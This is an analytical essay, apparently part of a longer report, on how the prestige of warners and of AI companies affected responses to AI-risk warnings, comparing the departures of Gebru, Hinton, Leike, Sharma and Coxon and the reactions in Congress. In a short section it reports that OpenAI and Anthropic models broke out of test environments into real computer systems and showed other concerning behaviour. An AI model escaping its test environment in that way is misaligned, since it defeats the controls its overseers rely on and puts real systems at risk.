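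Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which the same warning about an AI company comes from either a famous person or an unknown one. In a simple version, participants would read an account of a company skipping tests and say whether they wanted an official inquiry. The account would be attributed to either a laureate or an unknown engineer, and the company would be either celebrated or obscure. Varying both would separate the effect of the warner's prestige from that of the developer's. With about 1,600 participants for each kind of warner, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the share who wanted an inquiry.

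### Trust in AI scientists

An engineer who warns about AI belongs to a profession that Americans regard with some suspicion. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared attitudes to AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel of US adults surveyed between 2023 and 2025. AI scientists averaged 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.62 for climate scientists and about 3.6 for scientists in general, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*.

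The largest difference was on unintended consequences, where AI scientists scored 2.33 in 2025 and climate scientists 2.99. Respondents mainly doubted that AI scientists could avoid doing harm by accident, which is close to what the engineer alleges. This doubt could therefore weaken the company's reassurances and make the engineer's accusation more believable, even though both come from AI specialists. The surveys measured views of the profession as a whole, so they do not show whether people judge the company and the engineer differently.

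Political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate scientists. The political split in Engagious's July groups may therefore have had more to do with the three executives, or with the script, than with AI experts in general.

### Geoffrey Hinton before and after the Nobel Prize

Famous people who warn about AI include prize-winning scientists and chief executives, whom audiences have different reasons to doubt. Audiences may doubt Hinton because he has not seen the engineer's log, although he has no AI company to promote. A chief executive can ask for the log but has a financial interest in how the public interprets it.

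Hinton was already one of the best-known critics of AI when he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Reporters often called him the "godfather of AI", and his departure from Google in 2023 had made his warnings international news. He had also helped to create the technology he was warning about, which may have made him persuasive for the same reason that the criminal was.

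Hinton's Nobel Prize gave him a more prestigious title, but that does not show that anyone found his warnings more convincing. In the study of Howard Hughes investigators, scientists who were already eminent gained less from being appointed, which suggests that the Nobel made little difference to how specialists saw Hinton. It could have mattered more to a legislator or television viewer who had never heard of the Turing Award, which he had already won.

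Two California bills show how hard it is to tell whether a warner's standing changes the response. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Hinton had supported, nine days before the announcement of Hinton's Nobel Prize. A year later he signed SB 53, but that bill was milder, which is a simpler explanation for his decision than the prize.

A better comparison would be with Bengio, who gives similar warnings and shared the Turing Award with Hinton but has no Nobel Prize. Researchers could count how often newspapers quoted each man's warnings, and how often legislators invited or cited him, before and after October 2024. If the prize mattered, Hinton's numbers should have risen more than Bengio's. This comparison would still be imperfect, because Bengio also became more prominent at about that time as chair of an international report on AI safety.

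LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. An official who trusted whoever had the highest honours would have found experts on both sides until Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024. After that, the official would have had to side with Hinton, even though the prize was for his research, not his forecasts.

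*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also suggests that it is more relevant to ask what each expert has studied. Many of the experts surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and those who knew the least were also the least worried. The survey attributes their lack of concern to their lack of knowledge, but the reverse is also possible, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it.

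### When the person warning runs the company

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

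Most Americans agreed with it. From a poll of 2,407 adults that June, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July poll in which 70% of voters agreed. But Rethink Priorities also estimated that 68% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all in their daily lives.

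These polls do not show whether the famous signatures helped, because they did not compare people who saw the names with people who did not. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason people gave for rejecting the statement was that other problems mattered more, and 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Both objections are to the statement's claim rather than to the people who signed it.

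Other critics did object to the people giving the warnings. Some thought executives were warning about AI to publicize their products. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, instead accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, after its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI. On this reading, Anthropic frightens people to obtain rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

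Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main requirements. That is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it is weaker evidence that the warnings were sincere, because Anthropic already followed many of the practices the law required and so gave up little by supporting it. In the 1966 experiment, people could easily see that tougher courts would be bad for a criminal. It is much less clear whether regulation would hurt Anthropic, so people who hear the same warning can disagree about whether Amodei is speaking against his own interest.

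An executive who warns that AI is dangerous invites people to ask why the company is building it. By June 2026 this had become a familiar theme in coverage of Anthropic. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) described the company as the industry's "self-appointed safety leader" and its position as impossible.

That question was central to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei had signed the centre's 2023 statement, and the new one called his company "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It conceded that rivals were in the same race but singled out Anthropic for presenting itself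 as a safety company, so the company's prestige had attracted the criticism.

The critics also had prestige. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), The Next Web's report on the statement, had a headline that began with "Nobel and Turing winners". The signers included the Turing laureate Judea Pearl, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Of these six, only Pearl won his prize for work on AI. The awards helped make the statement news, but they are weak evidence that the signers understood Anthropic's safety practices.

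Anyone can check much of the case against Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement, and Constantin summarises the statement's charges, including that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A reader can compare the old policy with the new one without relying on Pearl. Judging whether these changes make the company unsafe is harder, and expertise does matter there.

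The signers also disagreed about almost everything else. They included campaigners for a pause in AI development and accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible. Agreement among such different people is usually better evidence than agreement among colleagues, but they may have signed for incompatible reasons. The statement criticises Anthropic for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which a safety campaigner could read as rules that are too weak and an accelerationist as rules that are too strict. Some signers also run AI businesses and might benefit if Anthropic lost standing.

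Anthropic's general defence, which predates the statement, is that powerful AI is probably coming whatever the company does, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the forefront than to leave the lead to others. On this view, warning about a technology while building it is consistent, and a promise to pause unilaterally could help a less careful rival. The argument is coherent, but any developer could use it to justify almost any pace of development, and outsiders cannot observe how rivals would have behaved if Anthropic had stopped.

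A week after the statement, Amodei was also disputing press coverage on another subject. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei had accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. An unknown engineer would usually find it harder to get a response into the news.

The share sale went ahead on November 19. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that it raised more than $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering, and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so the signature count comes from the organisers. The size of the sale does not show that investors disbelieved the signers. Investors had one day to react, and they could agree that Anthropic was reckless and still expect it to make a lot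 of money.

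## AI insiders' warnings from 2020 to 2026 compared

Jacob Coxon was a little-known 27-year-old researcher when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts on X drew more than 100 million views. More eminent people, including Geoffrey Hinton, had given similar warnings since 2023, but none had provoked as strong a reaction in Congress.

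In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) tried to explain the difference and collected view counts for three of the five departures in the table below. The last row lists later action on the same subject, whether or not the warning caused it.

| | Timnit Gebru | Geoffrey Hinton | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Google, December 2020 | Google, May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
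| Standing | Co-led an AI ethics team; known for research on bias | Turing Award winner; Nobel Prize came later | Co-led a team on controlling superhuman AI | Led a safeguards research team | Researcher with three years at AI companies |
| Employer's image | Leader in AI research, facing an antitrust suit | Famous, but behind OpenAI in chatbots | Famous for ChatGPT; recent boardroom crisis | The safety-minded developer | The same, but its models had broken into real systems |
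| Main claim | Language models have neglected social and environmental costs | AI could escape human control | OpenAI put products ahead of safety | The world is in peril | OpenAI and Anthropic are racing irresponsibly |
| Reach | Wide news coverage; no view count | Worldwide news; no single post to count | 6.1 million views | About 1 million views in 48 hours | More than 100 million views |
| Company's reply | Disputed the quality of her paper and her account of leaving | Said it was committed to responsible AI | Altman agreed there was more to do | Thanked him; said he was not head of safety | No immediate comment |
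| Colleagues | Nearly 2,700 signed a protest | Many leading researchers signed a similar warning that month | Open letter weeks later, mostly from former staff | Had little specific to confirm | Three safety researchers agreed in public |
| Officials, within weeks | Nine members of Congress wrote to Google | No clear response to him | Five senators wrote to OpenAI after two months | Little interest in Washington | Dozens of members of Congress called for action |
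| By December 2026 | No federal law on her concerns | Executive order, later revoked | California law protecting some insiders | No known action | Voluntary accord; no binding federal law |

### Four earlier departures

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several co-authors on the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. They warned that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from the internet and produce fluent text that can mislead people. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for doing so. Google said it had then accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work.

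Two days before Gebru announced her departure from Google, DeepMind, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, had presented the protein research that later won a Nobel Prize. Despite this success, nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest, and nine members of Congress wrote to the company about two weeks after she left to ask what had happened. Much of this support concerned how Google had treated her, and people could sign without sharing her view of language models.

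Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 was different because he did not accuse the company of anything. He told *The New York Times* that he no longer thought general AI was decades away, and he said publicly that Google had acted very responsibly. His was therefore a warning about a technology rather than an insider warning, and Google had little to rebut. The White House hosted the heads of four AI companies three days after the interview, probably too soon for Hinton to have prompted the meeting. In October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

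Jan Leike criticized OpenAI directly after resigning in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever had led a team there that looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and the company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do. Two months later, five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would keep its promise about computing power, which was the part of Leike's complaint that an outsider could check.

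In his letter resigning from Anthropic on February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let one's values govern one's actions. He did not accuse the company of a particular failing, so the letter gave officials nothing specific to ask about. Anthropic thanked him and told CNN that he was not its head of safety. That week, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that the business and technology worlds were obsessed with such warnings, but that the topic "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

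### What Coxon said and how far it spread

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up his shares when he left.

The Anthropic researcher who quit said that both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not say it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In his account, researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought private companies should not be making that decision alone. He also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His claims concern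 priorities and beliefs, and none is as specific as the engineer's log of skipped tests.

The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, whereas Lichtenberg gave the figure as views within days. The figure almost certainly counts views. X counts a second look on another device as a second view, so the number of people must be smaller, and a view doesn't mean that anyone read the post, let alone believed it.

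The other two counts, for Sharma's and Leike's posts, are less reliable. They come only from Lichtenberg's article, for which *Fortune* used generative AI as a research tool and had an editor check the facts. Sharma's count covers only the first 48 hours, and Leike's has no stated period. But even if Sharma's post eventually had ten times as many views as reported, Coxon's would still have had ten times more views than that. Gebru's posts cannot be compared by views because the platform did not display view counts in 2020.

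### What officials did next

Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than the response to earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and included statements from lawmakers who do not often engage forcefully in debates about AI. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. They proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a special session of Congress and a select committee. Senator Bernie Sanders, who already wanted AI regulation, said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

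The more surprising response came from Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Lichtenberg, he called the risk "scary as hell". He also said on television that he was writing a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Reuters reported that Thune was already working on the bill in July, well before Coxon resigned, so the dates don't support the claim in The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) that Coxon's post brought the three senators together.

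On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026) described concerns from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's leading Democrat, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and given AI companies a legal duty to take reasonable care, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the parties had not agreed on the text and that the committee could not take it up until after the November election.

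That same day, Cruz blocked another bill. Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single objection prevents. The bill would have created a safety board with enforceable standards and given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz shared the safety concerns but thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He also wanted federal rules to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

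The White House chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed an accord committing the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were already taking or had already promised some of the steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

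Interest continued after the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In a letter of November 19, Senator Hickenlooper told the candidates for Senate majority leader that the Senate was acting too slowly (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee and suggested considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), two Democrats and a Republican in the House were launching a caucus on AI safety in December, and Sanders was still calling for a pause. Congress had not yet passed a binding law on the catastrophic risks Coxon described.

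Coxon therefore got far more attention from legislators than his predecessors did, but not necessarily closer scrutiny of his employers. The responses Solender listed were bills, committees and sessions, with no inquiry into what Coxon had seen at OpenAI or Anthropic. The members of Congress who wrote to Google in 2020 had at least asked the company to account for its treatment of Gebru.

### The developer's prestige

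Five departures are too few to measure how much each of the six possible explanations contributed, but comparing two similar cases can show that an explanation is insufficient by itself. Sharma and Coxon left Anthropic seven months apart, and Congress ignored Sharma but seized on Coxon. Anthropic was already famous and well regarded when Sharma left. A general tendency to protect or punish admired companies would have affected both men, so it can't explain the difference by itself.

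Anthropic's reputation as a careful developer could have made Coxon's accusation more newsworthy, but Sharma had left the same company, so that reputation alone doesn't explain any difference in how their warnings were received. The reputation may have mattered more once people were already paying attention. In October, someone leaked an AI bill that Anthropic had drafted, and Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company, "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", was now on the defensive.

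Prestige is easier to see in the White House's response. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." In Goldman's terms, he was relying openly on the executives' reputations. On the Senate floor that day, Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, focused on their interests instead. He set aside the character of any individual executive and asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would restrain themselves at the expense of profit.

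However, Trump may have chosen the policy before he chose the reason for it. Two weeks before the signing, Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that he had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, and at the signing he praised the executives for the growth their technology would bring. Amodei was among the guests, even though the administration had been furious with Anthropic earlier in the year. If Trump's esteem for a company depends on its usefulness, that esteem is unlikely to be the main cause of his decisions.

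Money may also explain why some politicians defer to the leaders of AI companies. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, said that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them. In the Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 74% of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies, so politicians who defer to them are not simply following their voters.

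### The warner's prestige

Fame is an even weaker general explanation. Hinton was by far the best known of the five and Coxon probably the least, but Coxon got the largest response from Congress. Leike had led a prominent team and appeared on TIME's first list of influential people in AI, but his post got about a sixteenth as many views as Coxon's.

Hinton's is the only one of the five cases that fame explains well. He made no accusation, revealed no secret and praised his employer, so his resignation would hardly have been news if he had not been famous. His standing may also have helped Coxon indirectly, though the five cases cannot show whether it did. By 2026 lawmakers had heard for three years that a founder of the field was worried, which could have made an unknown researcher's warning sound less eccentric.

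Prominent people may also have had more influence on investors than on Congress. AI-related shares fell around the world on September 14, after leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to a Reuters report reposted in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). But investors had good reason to react to the executives' plans even if they found Coxon equally believable, because a chief executive, unlike Coxon, can cut a company's spending on chips and data centres.

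Coxon had other sources of credibility. He knew both companies from the inside and had given up shares, which people who distrust paid spokesmen might respect. But Daniel Kokotajlo had been ready to lose most of his family's wealth in 2024, and Congress reacted much less to him. The boldness of Coxon's prediction put off at least one senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

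### Confirmation by colleagues

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon within a day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account. The News International argued that this confirmation set Coxon apart from Hinton, Leike and Sutskever.

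The colleagues who backed Coxon gave strong evidence for his claim that people building AI fear it could kill everyone, because they were reporting their own beliefs while still working for the company. Their statements were weaker evidence of the danger itself, because close colleagues are not independent experts. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic was trying its best is also in some tension with Coxon's charge that the company was behaving irresponsibly.

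Lawmakers such as Sanders used the best-supported claim, that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. A politician can repeat that without knowing how AI works, and a company cannot easily deny it when its own head of alignment science has just said so.

The same explanation fits Sharma, whose letter contained little that anyone could confirm. It fits Leike less well, because Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do, although his admission was much milder than Hubinger's. If the number of supporters matters most, the explanation fails for Gebru, because nearly 2,700 colleagues backed her and the response from Congress was one letter.

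More than 1,100 AI company employees, some of them very senior, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg found that the political response to the letter did not match the response to Coxon. The number and seniority of supporters therefore seem to matter less than what they say. The July letter contained no accusations, whereas Hubinger admitted, unprompted, in his post that his employer had no plan for the problem he was in charge of.

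### Models that broke out of tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and entered real computer systems. None of the four earlier departures followed anything comparable. Officials could understand a break-in that the companies had admitted, even if they could not assess a forecast about superintelligence.

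Campaigners and politicians often mentioned the incidents alongside the warnings. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued in a letter to the Senate that the summer's incidents and the accounts of several whistleblowers together required a strong response (ARI, 2026). Senator Andy Kim cited recent safety disclosures when he spoke for Warner's bill. Two months later, Senator Chris Van Hollen, who was running for majority leader, justified his AI plan by citing recent cyber disruptions and fears of AI hacking, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

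Further incidents also help to explain why interest lasted. When PBS News interviewed Coxon on September 17 for *As AI behavior raises concerns* (2026), OpenAI had just announced six new instances of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. Readers who had doubted him the week before had new evidence to consider from one of the companies he had accused.

The incidents explain the timing of Congress's response less well. They were first disclosed weeks before dozens of members demanded action, whereas those demands came within days of Coxon's posts. The summer recess could account for some of the delay, but it is more likely that the incidents made the danger believable and Coxon gave lawmakers an occasion to talk about it. Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune were already writing a bill, so Congress might have been discussing some legislation that autumn even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic.

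### The backlash against data centres

Lichtenberg favours timing as the explanation. When Hinton left Google, data centres were not yet a political issue. Several polling organisations found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, almost exactly when Sharma resigned. In the first three months of that year, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre in their area.

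On this account, Coxon reached people who already resented the industry and were ready to hear something worse about it. The order of events from 2023 to 2026 fits this explanation. The explanation also suggests that Gebru's timing was unlucky, because she criticised the environmental impact of large AI models more than five years before it became a popular cause.

Resentment of data centres probably made it politically safer to criticise AI companies, but it does not explain what lawmakers proposed. People who fear higher electricity bills want limits on construction or a different way of sharing the cost. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a bill narrowly about data centres, but gave no sign of planning broader regulation of AI. The lawmakers who responded to Coxon talked about kill switches, pauses and human extinction.

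The election results do not settle the matter. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines the two subjects, so it does not distinguish voters who feared superintelligence from those who feared higher electricity bills. The approaching election also gave Democrats a reason to speak up, whatever they thought of Coxon. Many told reporters they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won, and blamed Republicans for doing nothing.

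### Availability cascades

Perhaps the size of the response had little to do with Coxon's message. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of examples, so each repetition makes the next person more likely to believe the claim and pass it on. Some also express concern to win others' approval. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones.

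A simpler version, the information cascade, shows how this can happen even among rational people. Suppose nobody knows whether a danger is real, and each person has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time. They announce their opinions one after another. If the first two raise the alarm, a third person whose own hunch is that there is no danger should still join them, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. Even if a thousand people end up agreeing, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the first two hunches, which would raise the probability of danger from 50% to about 84%. When there is no danger, the first two people will still both raise the alarm 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and everyone after them will join in.

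Lichtenberg points out that small accidents, such as which accounts share a post early, can set off a cascade. That could explain why Coxon's posts spread so much further than Leike's similar ones. If so, the 100 million views would not be evidence that Coxon was more credible than Leike.

The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still supported a select committee on AI, explaining that it would spare their own staff from having to learn about AI. A cascade driven by the wish for approval would also produce many people who publicly go along with a concern they privately doubt, but this lawmaker gave a different reason. One interview cannot show how common either motive was.

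A viral post is not enough to move officials, though. In the week of Sharma's resignation, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared the state of AI to the eve of the pandemic in a post that drew 56 million views in 36 hours. That same week, Axios found so little interest in Washington. Shumer wrote mainly about jobs and was not exposing an employer, so the comparison with Coxon is loose. Still, his post shows that a warning about AI could spread very widely before the data-centre backlash had fully developed, and that Congress could ignore it.

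The cascade theory is also hard to test after the fact, because almost any sudden surge of concern can look like a cascade. Researchers could partly test it using the exact times of posts and official statements. If lawmakers mostly spoke up after seeing colleagues do so, and gave no reasons of their own, their behaviour would suggest a cascade. If many had already asked the companies about the summer's incidents, the incidents would be the better explanation. A cascade that depended only on repetition should have faded when people stopped sharing the posts. Concern in Congress lasted at least until December, but new incidents and an election could have kept it going.

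### Warnings that never became public

All five of these people went public and got at least some attention, so comparing their cases can't show whether developers' prestige keeps other warnings from becoming public. Prestige might have most of its effect before a warning becomes public, by discouraging employees from speaking or by leading a manager, reporter or official to drop a complaint before anyone else hears of it.

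Suppose 100 engineers at admired companies and 100 at ordinary ones have equally serious concerns. Ten of the first group and 20 of the second go public, and half of the public warnings in each group lead to an inquiry. The admired companies would face five inquiries and the ordinary ones ten. Anyone who studied only the public warnings would still find a 50% success rate in both groups and conclude that prestige made no difference.

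Money and contracts could produce the same gap, as OpenAI's exit agreements may have done until May 2024. To count the hidden warnings, researchers would need companies' internal records or records from the agencies that receive reports. California's attorney general must publish annual summaries starting in 2027. If these leave out company names, researchers will learn more about how many warnings stay out of the news, but not whether the most admired developers account for more of them.
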